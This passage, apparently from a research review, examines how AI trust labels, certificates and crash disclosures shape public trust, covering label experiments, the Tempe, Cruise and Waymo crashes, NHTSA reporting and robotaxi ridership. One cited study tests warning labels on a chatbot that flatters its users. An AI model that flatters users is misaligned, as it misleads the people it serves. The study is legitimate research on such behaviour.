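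In theory, shoppers could break this pattern. If they worked out which makers weren't applying for labels and marked unlabelled products down to 1.5, makers of yellow products would start to apply. Only red products would then be unlabelled, and shoppers would mark those down to 1. Economists call this unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that finds unravelling is often incomplete in real markets. When nutrition labels are voluntary, for example, makers of healthier food tend to use them and makers of less healthy food often don't.

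Pfeuffer's participants had no reason to be suspicious of a missing label, so the experiment shows how shoppers react at first, not how quickly they would learn to be suspicious. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted an unlabelled one less and were less willing to use it, which suggests that some learning occurs.

This spillover would push more makers to apply, which a voluntary scheme needs, but it would also hurt a small company that has a good product and cannot afford the audit. It also complicates the claim that labels build trust in AI. If a label raises trust in one product by 0.1 points and lowers trust in its unlabelled rival by 0.1, an experiment that compares the two will show a gap of 0.2, although average trust has not changed. That gap benefits the company with the label, but it does not help a government that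 wants people to trust AI more in general.

Pfeuffer proposes making graded labels mandatory, so that nobody can hide a red rating. The proposal follows from the results, but somebody would have to decide what qualifies for each colour, and Pfeuffer concedes that objective criteria for this do not yet exist.

### Why the results conflict

Four of the experiments compared labelled AI with unlabelled AI in ways that are easy to set side by side:

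| Experiment | People | Each person saw labelled and unlabelled AI | Effect of a label on stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Yes | Higher, especially for high stakes |
| Pfeuffer (2026) | 100 | Yes | Green higher, yellow about the same, red lower |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | 128 | No | Higher |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 | No | None |

People may respond to a label mostly when they can compare products. Someone who sees only an adviser with a TÜV certificate has little idea whether the certificate is special, but someone who has just seen an adviser without one notices the difference. The smartwatch experiment fits this explanation, because approval clearly raised trust when people compared two devices but not when they rated them one at a time. Shops and app stores also let people compare, so the effect is not simply an error in the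 experiments. But comparison can't be the whole explanation, because the first experiment by de Almeida and colleagues found a gain when each person saw only one version.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, most easily when the same person rates the same kind of product with and without a label. Pfeuffer's participants had just read what the lights meant and answered questions to check that they were paying attention. When a green light then appeared above a question about trust, the expected answer was easy to guess. The question about price even asked how much more they would pay for the better-rated product. People who only wanted to please the researcher might have responded to the advertising slogans too, and Pfeuffer's participants did not. But this is mild evidence at best that they weren't trying to please, because nobody had explained the slogans to them.

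None of these experiments measured guessing directly, so it is hard to say how much of the gains came from guessing. It probably inflated the results of Scharowski and colleagues and of Pfeuffer more than the other results.

The wording of the label also seems to matter. Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV had tested FinBot and that it followed appropriate processes, but that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Most real seals carry no such warning, though it would be true of many of them. If the warning cancelled the reassurance, honesty about what the certificate covers partly explains why the label had no effect. However, the group given the mathematical proof read that FinBot reliably delivers the results it should, and they did not trust it more either. They read a different warning, that the proof did not cover standards and processes. Perhaps a formal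 proof means too little to most people to reassure them, which would fit the earlier finding that people understand such seals least.

Labels that explain more seem to work better. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the label listing principles had a larger effect than the bare one. In Pfeuffer's earlier experiment, text labels produced higher trust than traffic lights, though people would pay more for products with the lights. In the later experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly responded more strongly to the lights, trusting green products more and red ones less. Patients with high health literacy likewise responded more to approval in the smartwatch experiment, so labels may have the least effect on people who know less and most need somebody else's judgement.

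Tausch and colleagues also mention a "trust tipping point", the idea from research on web seals that a seal helps a site people are unsure about but adds nothing to one they already trust enough. This could explain why the Swiss label did more in high-stakes uses, where people may have started out more doubtful. It explains the FinBot result less well, because FinBot scored 3.16 out of 5 without a label, so trust had plenty of room to rise. Unless researchers say in advance where the tipping point lies, they can use it to explain almost any result.

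The simplest explanation is that an ordinary seal has a small effect and most of the experiments had few participants. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a much larger preregistered experiment, with 2,610 people, on a chatbot that flatters its users. A notice that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Notices that it flatters people, or that its flattery affects them, lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

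If a favourable seal has an effect of about the same size in the other direction, say 0.15 standard deviations, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Tausch and colleagues had about 130 in each. Small experiments on a small effect will produce mixed results, with some showing no effect and others exaggerating it, and the research on AI labels roughly fits this pattern.

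The warnings also had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people, so even a reliable effect on ratings would not show whether a label changes what people do.

### Who stands behind the label

Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal worked among people who trusted its issuer. That pattern would also produce small and uneven averages. Suppose a seal adds 0.3 points of trust among people who believe the issuer and nothing among everyone else. If one person in three believes the issuer, the average gain is 0.1 points, which most experiments would miss. A scheme could then increase its effect by choosing a more trusted issuer, without changing the check or the label's design.

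But the researchers did not randomly assign trust in the issuer, and people who trust institutions may be more trusting in general, including of AI, as the survey of young adults on automated vehicles also suggested. An experiment that varies the issuer avoids this problem. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments with 203 Germans, one on a high-risk use of AI and one on a low-risk use. The certifying organisation mattered most to how trustworthy people found the AI. How often it renewed the certificate and which criteria it used mattered moderately. A company's certification of its own AI, or its code of conduct, had a negligible effect.

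This agrees with the earlier conjoint study on vehicles, which Salge also worked on, and with the RAND survey, by different researchers. So it is fairly well established that a company's word adds little when people know it is vouching for itself.

Participants in a conjoint experiment are told who issued a label, but a shopper who sees a badge on a website may not be able to tell whether the company made it itself. The negligible effect of self-certification is therefore reassuring only for people who can recognise a self-issued label.

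In the study by Kahdan and colleagues, trust also depended on what the issuer had examined. For high-risk uses, people found a certificate for the AI application itself more trustworthy than one for how the company developed it or managed its AI in general. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's management of AI worked best. The high-risk result matches the vehicle experiment in which praise for the car's competence persuaded people more than praise for its maker's.

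*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) found in interviews that responsible authorities and personal experience seemed to be the two biggest sources of trust. One interviewee thought that users of AI should certify it themselves. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay people, reports that both groups preferred independent organisations, with government agencies also popular. Only one lay person supported certification by private companies. The lay people were more positive about certification than the experts, who wanted to know how sound the process was before they trusted the result.

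The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed also strongly preferred independent audits. They might not have counted the notified bodies behind the CE mark as independent, since these are legally third parties but collect fees from the manufacturers they check.

If people rely more on the issuer's name than on the criteria, a respected organisation that audits carelessly will mislead more of them than an obscure one would. TRUSTe, a well-known issuer of web seals, certified sites that were worse on average than sites without its seal.

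### What participants knew about real quality

Most of these experiments could not have shown calibrated trust, because the products and systems that Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues and Pfeuffer used were hypothetical or invented and had no real performance for trust to match. Pfeuffer concludes that graded labels help people calibrate their judgements, but the experiment assigned the lights at random. People believed a green light even though it carried no information about the system, so the same result shows that a false or careless label would work as well as an accurate one.

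In the FinBot experiment, half of the participants read after investing that the adviser had earned them 10% a year for five years, and the other half read that it had lost them 3% a year. Those who read about a gain trusted the adviser more, by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text gave the state of the market as one reason for each result. Five years of returns are a poor guide to an adviser's quality, yet they affected trust much more than a certificate or a proof did.

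Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, criticise judging calibration from general trust ratings without evidence of how well the system performs. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK worked through 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions, so that the researchers could separate what participants expected of the AI from what participants saw it do.

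Erlei and colleagues built a small market in which the labels were true. Over ten rounds, participants did three kinds of task, including judging whether a hotel review was fake. They could do each task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were "lemons", poor systems that were hard to tell from good ones. Some participants knew nothing about the systems, and others saw each one's accuracy. A third group, in the market with the most lemons, also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which affected how well it would work on new cases.

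Without information, people used AI too little when lemons (bad systems) were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing accuracy scores let people avoid many lemons, which made up for a doubling of the number in the market. The scores helped less when most systems were bad. They changed which system people chose, but not how often people handed over a task.

That is good evidence that honest labels can improve calibration, but it is also evidence against the hope that they will increase the use of AI. Even the people who saw everything handed only about 58% of their tasks to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with handing over all of them. The scores came from the researchers, so these people had no issuer to doubt. A real certificate is less precise and some people will not believe it, so the benefits would probably be smaller.

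*Certified But Imperfect*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarises the closest test of a certificate on AI of varying quality. In this experiment, 644 people identified bacterial infestations using a reliable or an unreliable AI that either had a certificate or did not. Before using the AI, they trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19) and were a little less watchful (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards the certificate had no direct effect on trust, which depended mainly on how reliable the AI had been. These figures need some caution because they come from the consultancy and not directly from the researchers.

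An unreliable AI disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and this lowered their trust further. Tausch and colleagues predicted the same effect for FinBot after a loss but found no clear sign of it, perhaps because reading one line of bad news affects people less than working with a faulty tool. One benefit of the certificate was that people followed the unreliable AI's correct advice more often.

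If this pattern holds, a certificate matters most before people have experience of a product, and people who use a chatbot every day will soon decide from experience whether to trust it. But a patient whose scan the software misread may not find out for years, if ever, and a passenger who has taken ten safe rides in a driverless taxi has learned almost nothing about how often it crashes. Their first impression of a certificate could therefore last much longer, whether or not it was accurate.

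## How crashes and crash disclosure change trust

A few safe rides give passengers little evidence of how safe a car is, so most people rely on what they hear about crashes. They may hear about one crash on the news, look up the crash record that a company or regulator publishes, or learn that a company hid something. A full record can be strong evidence of how often a car crashes, but a single crash is weak evidence. Hiding something is evidence about the company itself, however good its software is.

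### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. An operator sat in the car to supervise, so it was not strictly driverless. The final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, concentrated on Uber's inadequate safety culture (NTSB, 2019).

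By chance, researchers had opened an online survey about automated vehicles about two weeks before the crash, and they kept it open until April 30. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) compared answers from before and after the crash in a sample of 1,409 US adults. General impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all dropped significantly. The first three returned to earlier levels about a month after the crash, but perceived safety was still lower when the survey closed.

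A strength of this design is that respondents could not have guessed the researchers would study a crash, because the researchers did not know it themselves. But different people answered before and after, and the crash may have changed who wanted to fill in a survey about self-driving cars. Tapiro and colleagues accounted for age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of transport, but this solves only part of the problem. A Tesla also crashed in California on March 23 and killed its driver, so the later answers reflect two deaths.

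The recovery is less certain than the drop. If answers arrived at a steady rate, about 340 people responded before the crash and about 170 in each week after it. Comparing one of those weeks with the precrash period would usually miss a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. "Returned to precrash levels" may therefore mean that trust recovered fully, or only enough to make the remaining gap hard to detect.

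Other researchers compared opinion before and after Tempe with larger samples or different measures. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported on American Automobile Association (AAA) polls that asked drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. Morning Consult interviewed about 2,200 adults each time for *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018). In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) used software to classify 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes as positive or negative.

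| Measure | Before Tempe | After Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers too afraid to ride (AAA) | 63% (December 2017) | 73% (April 2018) |
| Adults who think self-driving cars are less safe than human drivers (Morning Consult) | 36% (January 2018) | 50% (March 29 to April 1) |
| Adults who think they are safer (Morning Consult) | 33% | 27% |
| Negative share of tweets about self-driving technology (Penmetsa and colleagues) | 14% | 46% |
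| Negative share of tweets about Uber (Penmetsa and colleagues) | 19% | 30% |

The 10-point rise in fear that AAA found is too large to be sampling error in polls of about 1,000 people. Millennials had the largest rise of any generation, from 49% to 64%. But AAA had found 78% of drivers afraid in early 2017, and that share fell by 15 points during the year, so fear was still lower after the crash than it had been 15 months earlier. Since opinion moved that far in a year without a famous crash, the Tempe crash may not explain all of the later rise.

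Only 60% of Morning Consult's respondents had seen, read or heard at least some news about the Uber crash. If all of the change in opinion came from that group, the 14-point rise in "less safe" answers equals a rise of about 23 points among people who knew of the crash. That is much larger than the effect of any certificate in the experiments on automated vehicles, although the poll has no comparison group.

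The tweets show the largest change but are the weakest evidence about trust. Software that scores words would count a tweet saying that a self-driving car killed a woman as negative, even if the person who wrote it had not changed their opinion. Tweets also leave out people who had nothing to add. In the last two rows of the table, negative tweets about the technology rose by 32 points and negative tweets about Uber by 11, although the investigators traced the crash largely to Uber's own practices. Uber's figure may have risen less partly because many tweets about Uber concern ordinary rides.

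YouTube comments followed a similar course to the survey answers. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018) scored comments about automated vehicles from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The scores peaked in February 2018, fell sharply in March and had risen again by the time of the study that summer. No study seems to have followed the same people for a year after the Tempe crash, so the evidence supports only a drop in trust that lasted weeks and a drop in perceived safety that lasted at least six weeks.

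Lowering one's trust a little after the crash was reasonable. In a commentary published just afterwards, Stanford CIS (2018), a law-school centre, noted that automated vehicles had driven far less than the roughly 100 million miles that US drivers cover for each death. One death could not establish a rate, but it was some evidence about the cars' safety. Suppose the test cars had driven 10 million miles in total. If they were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of at least one death by then would have been about 10%, even without counting the trained operators aboard to prevent one. Raising one's trust again a month later, when nothing new had come out about the cars, is harder to justify.

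### Why a death in a Tesla moved opinion less

The first widely reported death in a car using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, happened on May 7, 2016, and became public on June 30. In mid-July, the consultancy AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and compared the results with a similar survey from six weeks earlier. Lienert's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* reports that interest in self-driving had dropped by about three points, while awareness of the technology had risen by about ten. Chance alone could produce a three-point difference between two polls of that size.

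The Boston Consulting Group found little change either. It surveyed people in three countries that July and compared the results with August 2015. Willingness to try a fully self-driving car had fallen slightly in the United States and Germany, to 48% and 41%, and risen in China, from 75% to 81%.

Several things may explain the difference from Tempe. The man who died in 2016 had chosen to buy the car and switch the system on, whereas Herzberg was a bystander who had made no such choice. People can also blame a driver who fails to supervise the system as required. Fewer people may also have noticed the 2016 crash. In 2018, when fatal Tesla and Uber crashes happened within a week of each other, 40% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard at least some news of the Tesla death, compared with 60% for the Uber death. The gap between 3 points and 10 is only a rough guide, because "interest in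 self-driving" is a vaguer measure than fear of riding.

People judge crashes more harshly when a machine is clearly doing the driving. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants compared simulated accidents with the same causes and consequences, involving either an automated vehicle or a human driver. In five of six scenarios they blamed the automated vehicle more and trusted it less. In the sixth they blamed it less and trusted it more, and a follow-up experiment linked this to how capable they thought the vehicle was. If the public judges real crashes the same way, an automated fleet that crashes as often as human drivers will lose trust whenever one of its crashes makes the news.

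### What federal crash reports can show

NHTSA requires crash reports under a Standing General Order, a legal demand for information. The order binds only the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, not private owners or dealers (NHTSA, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*). The agency estimates about 110 companies and roughly 9,600 reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026).

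A company must report a crash if a driver assistance system or an automated driving system (Level 3 or above) was running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 and above, companies must also report crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow or caused more than a set amount of damage.

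NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order effective June 16, 2025. Companies now report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. They no longer file reports for months with nothing to report, and two companies need not both report the same crash unless they know different things about it. The new version also added a damage threshold, which ASA, a trade association for repair shops, put at $1,000. Because of these changes, a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

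The order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq, a legal-news site, reported that NHTSA planned to make it a permanent rule. In May 2026 the agency asked for approval to keep collecting the reports, and Waymo was still filing them in October.

The data are public, but nobody can calculate crash rates from them, because the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reviewed the reports on automated driving from 2021 to 2024. It found 89 Waymo, 50 Cruise and 10 Zoox crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's count is about nine times Zoox's, but the counts alone don't show whose vehicles are more dangerous.

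Waymo publishes its mileage. Of its 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. Zoox had ten crashes but published no mileage. Its rate would be 0.5 per million miles if its cars had covered 20 million miles, and 10 per million if they had covered 1 million, so Zoox could be much safer than Waymo or much more dangerous.

The counts also mislead because they include many minor crashes. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it kept were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. Until 2025, companies had to log incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Driver-assistance crashes, by contrast, are undercounted, because many makers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. A maker whose cars automatically send back crash data will report more crashes than a rival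 that knows about fewer of its own, and will look worse.

The reports also cover crashes that the automated car did nothing to cause. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces a report of one in Atlanta that October. A Waymo had stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street, and the truck's trailer hit its side as the truck turned. The passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. Readers who saw only the fields showing a Waymo, a crash and a hospital visit would probably trust the company less without having learned anything about its driving. The description of how the crash happened corrects this impression, but it is one of three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

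### Waymo's published record

Waymo voluntarily publishes the main figure missing from the federal data, the number of miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. The total was 170.7 million by the end of 2025. On the same public web page, which it updates in step with the federal reports, Waymo compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, covering injuries of any kind, serious injuries and airbag deployments. It also lists the federal report number of each crash it counted so that other researchers can redo the calculations.

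Waymo says the page is meant partly to build trust. Its introduction calls the trust and safety of local communities paramount and quotes David Zuby of IIHS, who says that such openness will "foster public trust". Waymo also uses the results in its publicity. Turnbull's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) described in October the company's case to a city that found the cars unnerving. The claimed reduction in serious crashes has been rising, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports it as 95% compared with human drivers.

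Outsiders can check much of Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers, which is unusual for a company claim. Waymo would be in trouble with NHTSA if it filed false crash reports, and IIHS used Waymo's mileage to make its own, smaller estimate of that advantage. But outsiders still have to take Waymo's word for the mileage, and Waymo chose the comparison, which covers surface streets but not freeways.

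Nobody seems to have measured trust before and after Waymo began publishing its crash rates, or before and after the federal data appeared. In the 2020 RAND survey, crash rates influenced people's safety ratings more than companies' own statements did, but Waymo's page is both a report of crash rates and a company statement. A simple experiment could show people the same crash rate attributed either to Waymo or to IIHS. The difference in trust would show how much of the benefit a company loses by reporting the figure itself.

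Most people have not absorbed the page's message. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 US adults in early May, 7% thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, and 65% thought it was less safe. While 21% expected widespread use of driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries, 34% expected an increase.

### Experiments with safety information

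In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), about 70 participants, split into three groups, read different information about the risks of automated driving and then rated their trust. The information accounted for about 43% of the variation in trust between people, a very large effect for a few paragraphs of text.

The participants then experienced automated drives, some with errors and some without. Errors greatly increased the risk they perceived, while the information they had read earlier made no detectable difference. With 70 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the reading, but the errors clearly had a much larger one. So safety statistics may matter most to people who have never been in an automated car, and nearly all Americans still haven't.

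Warning people about risk may also soften their reaction to errors. Errors raised perceived risk more among people who had received no risk information than among those who had read that the risk was high, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be chance. If a larger study confirmed it, companies would have a selfish reason to publish their failures early.

Safety information can be misleading. *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022) tried to lower some participants' trust by telling them that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. It tried to raise others' trust by telling them that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that self-driving vehicles could remove that error. The first comparison is weak because automated vehicles' records include scrapes that human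 drivers rarely report. The second message contains no data on how self-driving vehicles perform. Both read like facts from a reliable source, and most members of the public would have trouble seeing what was wrong with them.

Knowing more about the technology may not change much unless people also trust it. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports no significant link between people's knowledge of automated vehicles and the risk they saw in them, except through trust. The study was correlational and didn't test the effect of giving people new information, so it doesn't show that publishing data is pointless.

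The German experiment that Andor registered should give a firmer answer, because its groups of 1,000 are large enough to detect an effect of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The survey was due to run in spring 2024, but the registry entry contains no results.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over to the kerb, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour.

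Cruise's first public posts blamed the human driver, who had fled, and left out the dragging. The company met regulators and showed them video. For three weeks it carried on as usual and began driverless rides in Houston. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging.

Cruise denied hiding anything, then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and released its findings. The lawyers found that Cruise staff had tried in good faith to show officials the full video, sometimes with technical problems, but had failed to mention the dragging. They did not find that anyone had set out to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They also found that Cruise had kept giving the media and the public incomplete facts and video,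 according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not describe General Motors' internal discussions.

Cruise faced far heavier consequences than a company normally would for a crash that another driver had started. Two days after the suspension, it stopped driverless operations everywhere. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), it said it did so "to rebuild public trust". It recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

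There is little evidence on how the public reacted. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, studied the 29 posts Cruise published on the social network X between October 2023 and June 2024 and the 433 public replies. More than a third of the replies came on October 24, the day Cruise's permit was suspended, and another 28% came on October 27, just after Cruise announced it was stopping. Relatively few people had replied when Cruise first described the crash. The suspension seems to have drawn more attention than the collision, although Cruise also posted the most on October 24, which invites more replies.

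The software rated 59% of the replies positive and 21% negative. Replies were favourable in October, turned negative in April 2024 after Cruise had been silent for five months, and improved from mid-May as it posted about new technology and changes to the company. Testa and colleagues conclude that a company does better when its messages match how responsible the public holds it.

That conclusion needs a lot of caution. People who reply to a self-driving company's posts are often enthusiasts, and 433 replies over nine months is a small sample for any one month. The software adds up the emotional associations of single words, so it might count a complaint that Cruise had lost the public's trust as an expression of trust. The favourable mood in October also came while Cruise was still blaming the other driver, which would be an odd approach to recommend. The researchers' reading of the replies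 is more informative than the scores. People criticised Cruise for leaving out details and cutting the video, and asked for honesty. Some said they preferred Waymo's or Tesla's technology.

Research on other industries suggests that Cruise's rivals could have suffered too. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019) found that after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came out in 2015, the damage spread to other German carmakers that regulators had not accused. In *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, Chang and Rim (2026) ran two experiments on invented crises and found that trust in rivals fell when people saw the cause as a problem of the whole industry. The effect was weaker when the company in crisis had a history of crises, since people then blamed that company, and stronger when other companies had had similar crises.

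By that reasoning, Waymo was partly protected in 2023, because Cruise already had a string of safety problems and nobody had caught Waymo hiding a crash. A second company caught hiding a crash would probably do more damage to the rest of the industry than Cruise did. But the experiments used unfamiliar companies, and people may react differently to a technology they already fear.

No poll seems to have asked the same question about Waymo just before and just after October 2023. A 2026 *Chronicle* poll in San Francisco, where the dragging happened, suggests that any loss of trust did not last. Of the 1,077 registered voters surveyed, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to the trade magazine *Mass Transit*. By then residents had been seeing Waymo's cars on their streets for years, so the results reflect much more than memories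 of Cruise.

A brand can also keep people's trust after one of its own cars crashes. CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018) reports a survey by the car-shopping site Autolist, which asked 1,326 consumers in March and April 2018 which company they most trusted to bring out a self-driving car. Tesla led with 32%, just after a driver had died using Autopilot. Uber got 6%, and Waymo, whose cars had killed nobody, got less than 1%. Autolist had no earlier poll for comparison, and Uber may have scored badly before the Tempe crash too. Familiarity probably explains more of this ranking than safety does.

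### The incidents of 2026

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo with no one inside struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a stationary queue and crossed quickly between that car and the large vehicle in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour school zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A Waymo employee watching remotely from Michigan called 911. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives this preliminary account.

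Waymo behaved very differently from Cruise. It told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed its formal report on January 28, according to the notice that opened the agency's investigation (NHTSA, 2026). It also told the public that its software had braked hard and made the collision much less severe. Labour leaders still wanted the service suspended, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026). When the crash happened, federal officials were already investigating Waymo's cars for failing to stop for school buses, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

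No survey seems to have been running before and after this crash, as one was in 2018. The nearest evidence is a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, which includes Santa Monica, conducted between February 20 and May 10 (USC Schaeffer, 2026). MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most doubted the cars were safe and only 5% had used a driverless taxi service in the period the survey asked about. The survey began four weeks after the crash, which is too late to detect a fall in trust if trust recovers in about a month, as it seemed to after Tempe.

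YouGov's poll in May found that 69% of adults were very or somewhat worried about driverless cars and 71% favoured more regulation. Asked which was safer to meet at a crosswalk, 61% chose a car driven by an average person and 11% chose a driverless car. Without an earlier poll that used the same questions, nobody can tell how many of these people had changed their views because of the Santa Monica crash, or whether they had heard of it.

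Tracking data come closer to showing change over time. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the brand declined during the year while the share who would consider using it grew. Crashes and investigations may have hurt the company's image while its expansion into more cities made it a practical option for more people.

The most serious action against Waymo came in November, when the California DMV ordered its cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). By the next day, the company had stopped driverless freeway rides in every market (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026).

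It is too early to know what this did to trust. People may conclude that the cars are dangerous or that the regulator is paying attention. In the experiment on federal rules, a visible safety measure moved Democrats' trust in NHTSA and their trust in the technology in opposite directions. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so people would not have learned of the danger from it.

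## What people do when they can ride, choose or refuse

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a certificate changes what passengers do. A driverless-taxi company could run one without much difficulty. It could show a random half of the people who open its app a true statement that the state has authorised the service, show the other half nothing, and compare how many book a ride. Companies often test changes to their apps this way.

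Ride counts before and after an approval are a poor measure of trust, because the approval also determines whether people can ride. A taxi service without a permit has no paying passengers, so its paid rides rise from zero whatever people think of the permit. Expansions raise the same problem. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo expand its service to cover 18 counties, and in September Waymo gave about 24% more rides a week in the state than in July and August. But Waymo's cars had also just returned to the freeways, and nothing suggests that the permit persuaded anyone.

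The remaining evidence is indirect. It covers how many people ride, who they are, why they ride and what they pick when a survey offers them a choice.

### How many people ride

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts the increase since September 2025 at 50%. Waymo now runs commercial services in 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

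Ridership depends on what the company offers as well as on what people want. In July and August, rides in California dropped to about 288,000 a week, which Hubbard links to a pause in freeway trips that had lasted more than two months. The freeway order of November 2026 created bad news about Waymo but also took away its fastest routes, so a fall in rides afterward would not show that people had lost trust.

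In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the second. One explanation Hubbard offers is that the fleet grew faster than demand. If that is right, ride counts are now a better measure of how many people want to ride than they were when cars were scarce.

But ride counts don't show how many people have ridden, because a few enthusiasts can take many trips. Surveys put the share of US adults who have ever ridden at between 5% and 10%. Pew found 5% in February 2026. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report 7% from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March, and Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming for Everyone Else* gives Gallup's figure as about one in ten. Part of the difference may come from the wording. Pew asked about a "driverless car", while Batur and Pendyala asked about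 an "autonomous vehicle", which some people may have taken to include a friend's Tesla.

MyNewsLA reported that 5% of the Los Angeles County residents in the University of Southern California survey had used a driverless taxi in the previous year, and 28% had used Uber or Lyft. Waymo, which has run a commercial service there since 2024, served only part of the county, so many of the other 95% could not have ordered a driverless taxi from home. The 5% is about 64 of 1,280 people, too few to say much about riders as a group.

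Some customers have probably switched from Uber and Lyft to Waymo. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data firm Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. That is consistent with customers switching, but drivers would also earn less if more of them were competing for the same trips.

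In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, 28% of the people who had ridden in a driverless car did not say they would feel comfortable riding in one alone. They may have ridden out of curiosity or because a friend had ordered the car.

### Riders, their neighbours and everyone else

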